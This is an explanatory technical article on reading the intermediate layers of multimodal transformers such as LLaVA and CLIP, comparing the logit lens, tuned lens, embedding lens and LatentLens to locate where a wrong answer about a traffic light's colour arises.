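# Reading the intermediate layers of multimodal transformers to find where errors arise

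## Parts of a multimodal transformer and what its final answer hides

A multimodal transformer is a neural network that handles more than one kind of data, most often pictures and text, using the transformer design behind large language models. The most common type is the vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. It processes them through dozens of layers, each of which turns one set of vectors (lists of numbers) into another. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, read these vectors to learn what the network has extracted from a picture at each layer. They can use these readings to find where a wrong answer came from.

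Suppose a photograph shows a street crossing with a red traffic light. A user asks, "What is the color of the traffic light?", and the model answers "green". *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) uses this case as an illustration, not a recorded error, but errors of this kind are common enough. In the paper's tests, LLaVA-1.6-7B, an openly available model, wrongly answered 39.2% of questions about the color, material or shape of objects in ordinary photographs.

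### From pixels to visual tokens

LLaVA-1.5, an earlier version of that model, is about the easiest one to follow from end to end. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes each step in mathematical notation. The software first makes the photograph square, resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels, and cuts it into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. It then flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to produce one vector per patch. After resizing, a traffic light that fills 2% of the picture's width and 5% of its height is only about 7 × 17 pixels and falls on just a few patches.

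The patch vectors go into the vision encoder, a 24-layer transformer that LLaVA takes from an older model, CLIP. In each layer, an operation called attention adds a weighted mix of information from the other patches to every patch's vector. Any patch can draw on any other, so by the last layer the vector at the red lamp may also contain information about the pole, the street or the cars waiting below. The encoder outputs a table with 576 rows, one per patch, and $d_{\text{CLIP}}$ columns, where $d_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the length of the encoder's vectors.

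The language model works with vectors of a different length, $d$, so a connector converts the image vectors to that length. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original LLaVA, whose connector was a single matrix; LLaVA-1.5 uses two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Either connector turns 576 vectors of length $d_{\text{CLIP}}$ into 576 vectors of length $d$, called visual tokens. The software splits the question into $M$ text tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a stored vector of length $d$ for each. The language model then receives one sequence of $576 + M$ vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, where the image vectors also take their places in the sequence like the embedding of any other token.

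The number of visual tokens varies a good deal between models. InternVL3.5-14B divides a 448 × 448 picture into a 32 × 32 grid and merges each 2 × 2 block, which leaves 256 visual tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.6, also known as LLaVA-NeXT, encodes up to five views of one picture and can produce 2,880 tokens. Qwen3-VL also merges 2 × 2 blocks, according to its developers' *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Its smallest version has 16-pixel patches, so each visual token covers 32 × 32 pixels. In that version's language model, each vector has 2,048 numbers, according to *ReLoop-UME* (2026).

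### The decoder and its residual stream

The language model, or decoder, does most of the computing. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 it has 32 layers and holds more than 95% of all the parameters. Every layer has two parts. An attention part moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward part then works on each position separately. What matters most for reading the layers is that neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it:

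$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the attention part's output and $f_i^{l}$ is the feed-forward part's. After 32 layers, the final vector is the starting vector plus 64 updates. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of it as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. *Talking Heads* provides evidence for this account from two text-only language models, in which earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them. One such subspace in GPT-2 has only three dimensions.

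Every hidden state has the same length $d$, so a tool built for the last layer will at least run on any earlier one, which makes the logit lens possible. Each layer also adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, so a trace of "red" written at layer 10 is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. Even if the trace remains, later updates can outweigh it so much that it has almost no effect on the output.

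Each output token depends directly on only one vector, the hidden state at the last position after the last layer. The decoder multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If "green" has the highest probability, the model writes "green". The output does not show the other hidden states, which include 18,432 vectors for the visual tokens of one photograph (576 tokens across 32 layers).

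Training also did not tie those vectors directly to words. Liu and colleagues trained the first LLaVA in two stages, first the connector alone and then the connector and decoder together, keeping the encoder frozen throughout. In both stages, the training signal came only from the text of the answers. Training never rewarded the model for having the word "red" at the position of a red lamp, so whether the vector there encodes anything like that word is an open question for experiments.

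### What each position can depend on

The decoder, unlike the vision encoder, uses causal masking, which prevents each position from taking information from later ones. To decide how much position $i$ should take from position $j$, the model computes a match score, adds a mask value $M_{ij}$, and passes the results through a softmax. The mask value is 0 when $j$ is at or before $i$, and minus infinity when $j$ comes later. Because the softmax exponentiates its inputs, later positions get a weight of exactly zero.

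Most current models put the image before the question. In the first layer, the hidden state at the traffic light can draw only on its own position and those before it in the sequence. In the second layer, it can draw only on first-layer states at those same positions, none of which contains information from the question. The same reasoning applies to every later layer. Changing the question from "What is the color of the traffic light?" to "How many cars are there?" therefore leaves the hidden states at all visual tokens unchanged in every layer.

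This makes diagnosis easier. Veikherman and colleagues list eleven colors in their prompt as permitted answers, including "red". A trace of "red" at the question's token positions might come from that list, but a trace at the visual tokens can't.

However, the guarantee depends on the order of the input, so one has to check it for each model. *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) notes that in practice the visual tokens often go in the middle of the instruction, where the text before them can influence them. The first LLaVA was trained on conversations that put either the picture or the question first, at random. PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model from Google, drops the mask over the picture and the prompt, so its image tokens can draw on the question from the first layer. *PaliGemma* (2024) reports that versions with more masking still worked but did clearly worse. In such a model, a reading at the visual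 tokens reflects both the picture and the question.

The last position before the answer comes after the whole picture and the whole question, so it can draw on both, and it must do so because the model produces the first word of the answer there. Neo and colleagues tested how this position gets information about the picture by cutting attention links in LLaVA-1.5 on 100 questions about objects. Cutting the links from an object's visual tokens and their immediate neighbors to the last position had no effect in layers 1 to 10. It reduced accuracy to 82% of the normal level in layers 15 to 24, and to 67% across all layers. So some of the information travels directly, in the middle-to-late layers. The remaining accuracy suggests that there are other routes too. The question's tokens are the obvious candidate, because they also come after the picture.

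That leaves three places to read. The layers of the vision encoder show what the model has extracted before any language is involved. The visual tokens inside the decoder show what came through the connector and how the language model's layers have changed it. The pre-answer position shows what the model is about to output. In the first two places, one also has to choose which patches to examine, and those covering the object seem to be the right place to start. Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens covering an object and its immediate surroundings, 33 on average, with an uninformative average vector, and LLaVA-1.5 stopped mentioning the object in 72% of the descriptions that had included it. Replacing 40 random tokens had that effect in about 2%.

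### Two explanations for the same wrong answer

If the model answers "green" when the traffic light is red, there are two possible explanations. The lamp may have been too small or too blurred for the model to encode its color. Or the visual tokens may have encoded "red", but the decoder either failed to carry that information to the pre-answer position or carried it there and a stronger signal overrode it. One likely source of that signal is the language prior, the answer that the text and the training data make probable whatever the picture shows.

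Veikherman and colleagues name and define the two explanations. Suppose a model answers a question about a picture incorrectly, and the true answer is $Y$. Let $\phi = 1$ if the model's internal representations contain enough signal to support $Y$, and $\phi = 0$ if they don't. An error with $\phi = 0$ is a representation failure, in which the evidence for the right answer was never encoded, and an error with $\phi = 1$ is a utilization failure, in which the evidence was encoded but not successfully used. For a question about an attribute, such as the color of a traffic light, the representations must both locate the traffic light and favor "red" over the other colors at that location, so a red car elsewhere in the frame doesn't count as evidence.

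The distinction matters because the two failures need different remedies. A representation failure calls for a better vision encoder, or perhaps just more pixels, while a utilization failure calls for better routing of information the model already has (by their estimates, the more common need in the two models they tested). Neither the answer nor a printout of the raw vectors reveals $\phi$, since nobody can tell by inspection whether several thousand numbers "support" the word red. Determining $\phi$ requires some further instrument, and the result is only as reliable as that instrument.

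The color might also be recoverable from the encoder's layers but lost in the connector. A test on the decoder's visual tokens would then indicate a representation failure, while a test on the encoder would show that the evidence was encoded, so the label is meaningful only if we know which component was tested.

A correct answer can also mislead, because a model can name an object from context alone. Neo and colleagues had to discard images in which LLaVA still named an object after they had covered it with noise. In some newer models, it is also unclear where the image information behind an answer entered the decoder. DeepStack, a design that Qwen3-VL has adopted, feeds image features to the decoder at its input and adds more at deeper layers. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recolored one object in a photograph from red to blue and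 fed the altered version only to the input or only to the deeper layers. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of the answers about the object changed when the deeper layers received the new color, and 5% changed when the input did. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, no answers changed when the deeper layers received it, and 65–74% changed when the input did. Normally the input and the deeper layers receive the same picture, so the output doesn't reveal this difference. The added features also make the intermediate layers harder to interpret. Qwen3-VL adds them after each of the first three decoder layers, so a color that appears in the visual tokens there may have come directly from the encoder.

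### Two other designs

CLIP-type multimodal transformers have an image encoder and a text encoder but no decoder, so they don't write text. Training pushes the two encoders to produce similar vectors for a picture and its caption. To get an answer about the traffic light's color from such a model, one compares the image vector with the vectors for "a red traffic light" and "a green traffic light" and takes the closer match. Because there is no pre-answer position, researchers can read only the layers of the two encoders. Findings about CLIP are still somewhat relevant to LLaVA because LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder.

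Text-to-image models work in the opposite direction. A text encoder turns a prompt into vectors that guide an image generator, usually a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. If the prompt asks for a red light and the picture shows a green one, either the text encoder failed to encode "red" for the light or the generator failed to use it, and the picture alone doesn't show which. In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) cover both designs alongside vision-language models and find that methods built for text-only language models carry over with moderate adjustments.

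### Instruments and order of work

Those methods come in three kinds. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a specific fact, such as the color of the light, from hidden states. A lens translates a hidden state into words or pictures a person can inspect. An intervention is a deliberate change to a hidden state or an attention link, made to see whether the output changes. Lin and colleagues distinguish passive tools, which map what the representations contain, from interventions, which can show that the contents matter for the answer. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *LATENTLENS* that the common lenses closely resemble a linear probe, but use a matrix the model already has instead of one a researcher trains.

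Reading a model's intermediate layers requires access to its weights and its activations (the vectors it computes on a given input). Services that return only text provide neither, so most of the published evidence concerns open-weight models, and outsiders can't check how far it applies to closed ones.

For the traffic light, the first step is to read the layers for an initial guess at what they contain. The second is to test for evidence of "red" at the light's position, because a poor lens may show nothing even when the evidence is there. If the evidence is missing, the next places to check are the connector and the encoder. If it is present, the next step is to find the depth at which "green" overtakes "red" and intervene there to check whether the suspected cause changes the answer. Repair comes last, since a sharper vision encoder would help little if the visual tokens already contained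 the red light.

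## Reading the language model's layers as words

The simplest way to read a hidden state is to treat it as if it came from the last layer. This method, called the logit lens, applies the decoder's unembedding matrix to a vector, such as the one at the red lamp after layer 10, to see which words score highest. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, for the text-only model GPT-2. Neo and colleagues later tried it on the visual tokens of LLaVA and were surprised that it worked at all.

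Reading the language model's layers as words works less well on pictures than on text. Researchers have since proposed several alternatives, one of which finds readable content in almost three times as many visual tokens.

### The logit lens step by step

We can read the visual token at position $i$ after layer $l$ from its hidden state $h_i^l$. Applying the decoder's final normalization rescales this vector to a standard size, and multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives one score (a logit) for each vocabulary token. The few words with the highest scores are the reading.

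$$\text{LogitLens}(h_i^l) = \text{Norm}(h_i^l)\,W_U$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what this formula omits. The decoder's real output also includes everything that the later layers add:

$$\text{logits}_i = \text{Norm}\Big(h_i^l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} u_i^k\Big)\,W_U$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $u_i^k$ is the combined update from the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $k$. The logit lens sets the sum to zero, so a reading shows what the decoder would output if all its remaining layers did nothing.

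As an invented example, suppose hidden states had three numbers instead of several thousand, and the vocabulary had only four tokens: "red", "light", "green" and the word fragment "ish". Their unembedding vectors are (3, 0, 0), (2, 2, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The hidden state of the visual token at the lamp is (1, 1, 5) after layer 10 and (10, 2, 2) after layer 20. Normalization divides each state by the root mean square of its numbers, which is 3 at layer 10 and 6 at layer 20, giving (0.33, 0.33, 1.67) and (1.67, 0.33, 0.33). Each vocabulary token's score is the dot product of its unembedding vector and the normalized state, so "red" at layer 20 gets 3 × 1.67 = 5.

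| Word | Score, layer 10 | Probability, layer 10 | Score, layer 20 | Probability, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1.0 | 2% | 5.0 | 70% |
| light | 1.3 | 2% | 4.0 | 26% |
| green | 0.7 | 1% | 2.0 | 3% |
| ish | 5.0 | 95% | 1.0 | 1% |

The lens returns "ish" at layer 10 and "red" at layer 20. The layer-10 state already contains some "red" in its first entry, but the large third entry outweighs it, so the top word alone doesn't show it.

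Some papers leave the normalization out of their formulas. Dividing a state by one number can't change the ranking of the words, but it does change their probabilities. Without normalization, "red" at layer 20 would get 99.8%. Real normalization layers also have learned weights, which can change the ranking too.

Repeating the procedure for every layer and position fills a grid, with layers along one side and positions along the other. As Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe in *PatchLens*, each cell conventionally shows the most probable token, colored by its probability, its rank or the entropy of the distribution. The full grid for one photograph is too large to read, so people look at slices of it. They can follow a single patch through all the layers, lay the words from a single layer over the photograph, or choose a word, such as "cat", and color each patch by the probability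 of that word. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) call this last view an object confidence map in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*. They note that earlier work took the maximum over all layers for each patch, which gives a word more chances to score highly by accident.

### Why a last-layer matrix can read earlier layers

In GPT-2's 48 layers, the readings usually went from nonsense to words of roughly the right kind, and then to good guesses at the next word, often long before the last layer. For instance, after "model with 175", intermediate layers gave "million", while the text continued with "billion".

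nostalgebraist offers two reasons why this works. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so it is easy for a layer to learn to leave a vector mostly as it is. Training also penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few large ones. Together these tend to keep all the layers in the same coordinate system. They don't guarantee it, though. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same answers, and the logit lens would then return gibberish.

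Even in GPT-2, the lens can miss information in the model. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that said what people mean when they say "plasma", and then repeated the phrase up to that word. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens ranked the word first only in the very last layers. Earlier layers must have carried some trace of the word in a form that the lens ranked low.

Visual tokens add another mismatch. At a text position, training pushes the final state toward predicting the next token, so the readings can converge on that prediction. LLaVA's training set no such target at visual positions, so a reading that describes the image patch is a by-product of how image vectors fit into the language model's space.

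Neo and colleagues found that the words decoded from visual tokens were often more specific than the object's name. Veikherman and colleagues sampled five visual tokens inside each of several objects and decoded them at every layer. The tokens on a plate gave uninformative words until the middle layers, then "plate", "white" and "round". For two other objects, "hat" and "bowl" already ranked first in the earliest layers, while "red" and "glass" appeared later. The layer at which a word appears evidently varies, and an object's name may appear well before its color.

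Readings like these are also fairly rare. When Neo and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-2B on 253 photographs, only 6.5% of visual tokens, on average, gave the correct object class in the best layer.

### How the logit lens misleads on pictures

The logit lens may return a likely next word rather than what the patch contains, because it uses the unembedding matrix, which serves to predict the next word. Krojer and colleagues show this with a picture of printed text. At a patch where their own method returned "couch", the logit lens returned "potato", presumably from the phrase "couch potato". Someone who took this literally would conclude that the model had misread the word.

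Readings also come out as word fragments, punctuation, unprintable characters and unrelated Chinese words. This is partly because the vocabulary contains pieces such as "elf", from "belfry", that mean something else or nothing on their own. Krojer and colleagues found that a higher logit did not necessarily go with a more meaningful word, so the score can't reliably separate good readings from bad ones.

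A strong component unrelated to the picture sometimes hides the useful part. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that in layers 26 to 28 of a decoder, image patches read as commas, "a" or "in". Removing a direction common to text representations makes patches read as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". In the invented example, setting the third entry of the layer-10 state to zero likewise removes such a component, so that "light" comes first and "red" second.

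The lens works worst at early layers. It sets the later updates to zero, but these may be far from zero on average, so the unembedding matrix can receive a kind of vector that it never received in training. Belrose and colleagues also found that the spread of hidden states along different directions drifts steadily from layer to layer, often with a sharp change at the end. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, a text-only model, the lens systematically favored some words over others. The gap between its average word frequencies and those of the real output was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the real outputs of a small and a large model of another family. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top reading was often just the input word.

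*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that in early layers, most top readings came from outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. The rest of the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a lens that picked words almost at random would give the same result. An odd, rare word at an early layer is therefore weak evidence about the patch.

According to Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, the lens's confidence maps also often fail on models newer than LLaVA, such as Qwen2.5-VL. They attribute this to local image information spreading from visual tokens into text tokens. This explanation is doubtful, at least as a claim about what happens during a single run. Copying information to a text position doesn't remove it from the visual token, and under causal masking the text after an image can't alter the visual tokens. A poor fit between the lens and the newer model would produce the same blurry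 maps.

### Other lenses in the same notation

Krojer and colleagues describe lenses with a common scheme, in which each lens has a set of candidate descriptions and a reference vector for each candidate $j$. The lens scores the hidden state $h$ against each reference vector and returns the best-scoring candidates. In the table, $w_j$ is the unembedding vector of word $j$, $e_j$ is its input embedding (its stored vector at the decoder's input), and $r_{j,t}^{(m)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ in sentence $j$ after layer $m$. The function $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors regardless of their lengths.

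| Lens | Score | Assumption about intermediate states |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $\text{Norm}(h)\cdot w_j$ | They already use the final layer's coordinates |
| Tuned lens | $\text{Norm}(A_l h + b_l)\cdot w_j$ | One linear map and one shift per layer convert them to those coordinates |
| Embedding lens | $\cos(h, e_j)$ | They lie near the input embeddings of words |
| LatentLens | $\cos(h, r_{j,t}^{(m)})$ | They resemble some word in some sentence at some layer |

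The embedding lens suits questions about what comes through the connector. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, point out that the logit lens can't separate content already in the arriving image vectors from content the language model added. They compared visual tokens with input embeddings instead, which matched more of the annotated object labels in shallow and middle layers than the logit lens did. Still, only about 2% of the tokens inside an object's bounding box had the object's label among their top five words at the decoder's input, and only about 10% did after layer 7.

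Fan and colleagues also found evidence that some meaningless readings are not errors of the lens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, roughly 30% of visual tokens were nearly identical from one photograph to the next and read as punctuation or partial syllables. Removing them raised the model's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other visual tokens lowered it to 50.1. The fragments were probably an accurate reading of vectors that contained nothing specific to the image.

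The tuned lens tackles the drift between layers. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues learned a $d \times d$ matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$, starting from a map that changes nothing. Training adjusted them to minimize the difference between the lens's word probabilities and the model's own final ones:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{\text{lens}}(h^l)\big)\big]$$

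$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, not the true next word, so its training doesn't reward learning facts that the model lacks. In text-only models of up to 20 billion parameters, it predicted the final output much better than the logit lens and had far less bias. A lens trained on LLaMA-13B also worked almost as well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* checked whether the tuned lens's early readings were an artifact of its training, and concluded that they reflected information in the layers. The Jacobian lens, a related method, derives its map from the average linear effect of a hidden state on the final layer.

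LatentLens, from Krojer and colleagues, uses neither of the model's word matrices. It first runs many sentences through the same language model and stores the hidden states of their tokens at several layers. To read a visual token, it finds the most similar stored states, from any layer, and returns their words with the sentences they came from. For a patch on a church tower, it might return "clocks" from "stone tower with gold clocks". Word fragments are no longer a problem because the sentence shows the whole word.

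### The comparison on 15 models

Krojer and colleagues compared LatentLens with the logit lens and the embedding lens on 15 vision-language models. They built nine of these by pairing each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), and trained only the connector, on detailed image captions. The other six were existing models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, including LLaVA-1.5-7B.

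The stored sentences were 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs. For each language model, the team kept states from eight layers and at most 20 per vocabulary token. Running the sentences took about 2 hours of GPU time, and building the index brought the total to 13 hours. The index took up about 26 GB, and a search took about 29 milliseconds per image. A random 1% of the store took up only about 250 MB and still made 67% of tokens readable in tests on three models, compared with 72% for the full set.

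For the main test on their own nine models, the researchers picked 100 patches from 100 images and took each lens's top five words at nine layers. GPT-5 received each image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbors, and judged whether each word named something visible in the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. A token counted as readable if at least one of its five words was related. As a check, the researchers labeled 1,020 cases by hand, and GPT-5 agreed with their majority label in 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. This is conventionally considered substantial agreement, although the labelers had also designed the method.

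Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were readable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. These rates depended strongly on depth. In the nine purpose-built models, the logit lens stayed below 25% in the lower layers but reached 60–80% at layers 24 and 30 of the models using OLMo. LatentLens mostly stayed between 60% and 85% at every layer, but dropped to about 53% at the last layer of some OLMo models. The main gain from LatentLens is therefore in early and middle layers, since the logit lens can do about as well near the output.

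The share of tokens readable with the embedding lens depended heavily on the language model: it was 34–62% in OLMo-based models and under 20% in those based on Qwen2. These figures are much higher than the 2–10% from Fan and colleagues because the scoring is more generous. Fan and colleagues required the exact annotated label, whereas GPT-5 would also accept "white" or "furry" for a patch of a white dog. Percentages of readable tokens from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

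LatentLens takes its words from descriptions of photographs, which are more likely to fit any picture, but this seems to give it only a small advantage over other methods. In Krojer and colleagues' training records for one model, the judge accepted only about 12% of LatentLens readings after 100 training steps, when the connector had learned very little, and 71% after full training on the same data.

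The tuned lens brought essentially no gain over the logit lens in the average percentage of readable tokens. The team trained it on about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 images, for the three models on which the logit lens had done worst and the one on which it had done best.

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
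| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

With OLMo and CLIP, the tuned lens improved readability in the early layers but reduced it by 31–44 percentage points at layers 24 to 31. The training target is a likely reason for the drop. The tuned lens is trained to match the decoder's final output at each position. At a visual token, that output is a next-word prediction that was not trained to describe the patch, so matching it more closely may not produce a better description.

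### Why early visual tokens resemble mid-layer text

LatentLens can match a visual token with text from any layer, so Krojer and colleagues also recorded which layer the matches came from. Visual tokens at the decoder's input matched text from later layers rather than text at the input. In OLMo with SigLIP, most of their nearest neighbors were text states from layer 8. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, the closest text came from layer 16 whatever layer the visual token was in. All six existing models showed a similar jump at the input, which the paper calls the Mid-Layer Leap.

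Their explanation is that visual tokens already contain context when they reach the decoder. The input embedding of the word "light" is the same vector in "traffic light" and "light lunch", so the decoder needs several layers to separate the two meanings. For the patch at the lamp, the vision encoder has already added information about the surroundings. Measurements of how much the vectors change across layers fit this explanation. In the purpose-built models, the similarity between a text token and its input vector often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while for visual tokens it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers.

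Vector length is probably part of the reason too. In these models, visual token vectors are often 10 to 100 times as long as text token vectors, so an update of a given size changes their direction less. Fan and colleagues tested this by shrinking the visual tokens to a hundredth of their length before they entered the decoder. The early layers then changed them about as much as they change text tokens, but the model understood images less well. When they retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with visual tokens entering at layer 5, its average score was 53.3, slightly above the original model's 52.7.

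This helps explain why the embedding lens, which compares visual tokens with words that have no context yet, finds so little in some models. This also means that "layer 1" refers to different stages of processing for a word and for a patch.

The pattern is weaker in models whose language model was also trained on images. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the jump at the input goes only to layer 4, and a visual token's similarity to its input vector falls from 0.96 to 0.10 across the layers. In such a model, an early-layer reading of a token may be a poor guide to the same token in later layers.

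### Limits of LatentLens

LatentLens can return only words in its store. Krojer and colleagues warn that Visual Genome captions may give poor readings of specialized scientific images or non-Western scenes. The captions also favor objects, which partly explains why 45–50% of the returned words are nouns. Color words make up 5–6% of the results in early layers and about 3% in late ones, so the absence of "red" from the top five words at a traffic light is little evidence that the model failed to encode the color.

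The sentence around a matched word also needs careful reading, because it describes a different photograph. A phrase such as "five stars on the side of the bus" may match because of the stars alone. In a sample of 50 readable tokens, the words before the match improved the description in 64% of cases and misled in 8%.

Another weakness is that about 16% of the accepted words described something elsewhere in the picture, and the main percentages include them as successes. In the traffic light example, the word "red" at the lamp's patch could come from a red car.

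LatentLens also did worse on some larger models. It made 55–62% of tokens readable in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only 33–35% in LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Molmo-72B reached 78%. Krojer and colleagues leave the cause open, which matters for diagnosing models larger than the 7-billion-parameter ones that most studies use.

Above all, nobody has shown that what these readings find affects the model's answers. When a reviewer asked Krojer and colleagues how they knew that the top results influence behavior, they replied that they didn't know. They had tried deleting either readable or unreadable tokens to compare the damage, but some language models behaved strangely and the results were too preliminary to publish. Readable tokens also aren't necessarily accurate or useful. LLaMA3 with DINOv2 had more of them than LLaMA3 with SigLIP (77%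 against 62%) but wrote much worse captions, scoring 4.5 out of 10 against 7.0.

### Choosing a lens

On current evidence, LatentLens is the best of the four methods for finding out what a patch contains in the early or middle layers. The 1% store is enough for a first look, but it has to come from the language model under study, and a specialized subject needs sentences about that subject. At the decoder's input, either LatentLens or the embedding lens can show what came through the connector. The embedding lens needs no preparation, but a blank result from it is nearly uninformative in Qwen2-based models.

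The logit lens reads a layer as a prediction of the next word, which suits the pre-answer position, where the aim is to find out what the model is about to say. It is a reasonable choice for the later layers. For earlier layers, a tuned lens trained on text positions is probably better, since its failure on visual tokens is not evidence that it fails where the model does predict words. The evidence for the tuned lens comes from text-only models.

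Questions about particular words, such as "red" against "green", call for comparing the words' ranks in the whole vocabulary, because a list of the top five words discards that information. Evidence scores built on ranks make this comparison systematically. A confidence map from the logit lens shows where in the picture one word is strongest. It is quick to make but needs to be tested on the model being studied.

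Any lens is worth testing in the same way, by reading the patches at the lamp in photographs of red traffic lights that the model describes correctly. If "red" doesn't appear there either, we can't infer anything about the error from its absence in the failed cases. If it does appear, the lens can at least pick up the color in that model. But Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked word, and that a model may rely on information that never ranks high. Testing whether the answer depends on what the lens found requires an intervention.

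## Extending word readings into the vision encoder

The lenses covered so far read the decoder. If none of them yields "red" at the traffic light, the next place to look is the encoder's layers. The logit lens doesn't work directly on those layers because the encoder's vectors have the wrong length for the unembedding matrix.

Some encoders have their own output head. CLIP ends with a matrix that maps its representation of an image into a space shared with text, and an image classifier ends with one that scores classes. Applying such a head to an early layer has two problems. The head was trained on the final layer's coordinates, and early layers affect the output mostly by changing what later layers do. The second problem is easy to see in CLIP because its image vector is a sum of terms, one for each part of each layer.

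### What each layer of CLIP contributes

CLIP processes an extra vector, the class token, alongside the patches. The class token collects information from the patches through attention, and a matrix $P$ maps its final state into the shared space. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the resulting image vector as

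$$M(I) = P\,h_{\text{cls}}^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,a_{\text{cls}}^{l} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,f_{\text{cls}}^{l}$$

Here $h_{\text{cls}}^{0}$ is the class token's starting vector, and $a_{\text{cls}}^{l}$ and $f_{\text{cls}}^{l}$ are its updates from the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $l$. The formula leaves out normalization. Every term lies in the shared space, so the dot product of a term with the text vector for "a red traffic light" measures how much that term adds to the match with the caption.

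To find out which terms matter, the researchers replaced some of them with their averages over many images and measured how well CLIP classified photographs. Replacing all the feed-forward terms lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points in three CLIP models; in ViT-L-14, it fell from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the attention terms of every layer except the last four also made little difference, but accuracy collapsed when they replaced those of the last four as well.

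The early layers add almost nothing directly to the image vector, so an output head applied to one of them has little direct contribution to measure. These layers can still matter indirectly, because the experiment removed only their direct contributions and left intact everything that later layers compute from their output.

Within the late attention layers, the sum splits further. Attention head $k$ of layer $l$ takes the following contribution from patch $i$:

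$$c_{i,l,k} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,k}\,W^{l,k}\,h_i^{l-1}$$

The number $\alpha_i^{l,k}$ is the attention weight from the class token to the patch, and $W^{l,k}$ is a learned matrix. Summing the contributions over patches gives one vector per head, and summing over heads and layers gives one vector per patch.

Gandelsman and colleagues described a head in words by comparing its outputs for many images with a large pool of descriptions written by ChatGPT. Their algorithm picks the description along which the outputs vary most, removes that direction from the outputs, and repeats. For one late head it returned "A charcoal gray color" and "Image with a red color", and for another "Image with six subjects" and "The number fifteen". On Waterbirds, a bird-classification test with misleading backgrounds, removing the heads whose labels related to the misleading cue raised accuracy on the worst-affected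 group from 48% to 73%.

The head contributions above go into the class token, but LLaVA's connector works on the patch vectors, so finding a color head in CLIP doesn't show that LLaVA receives the color.

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), by the same three researchers, traces earlier neurons through later attention heads. Suppose a neuron in the feed-forward part of layer $m$ adds a fixed vector $w$, scaled by its activation $g_i$, to the residual stream at patch $i$. That has no direct effect on the class token. But any later head that attends to the patch carries the vector with it, and the neuron's total contribution along these routes is

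$$\sum_{l>m}\;\sum_{k}\;\sum_{i} P\,\alpha_i^{l,k}\,W^{l,k}\,g_i\,w$$

This vector also lies in the shared space, so one can compare it with text. The formula treats the attention weights as fixed and covers only routes through one later head. Longer routes through a second head or another feed-forward layer need a different method.

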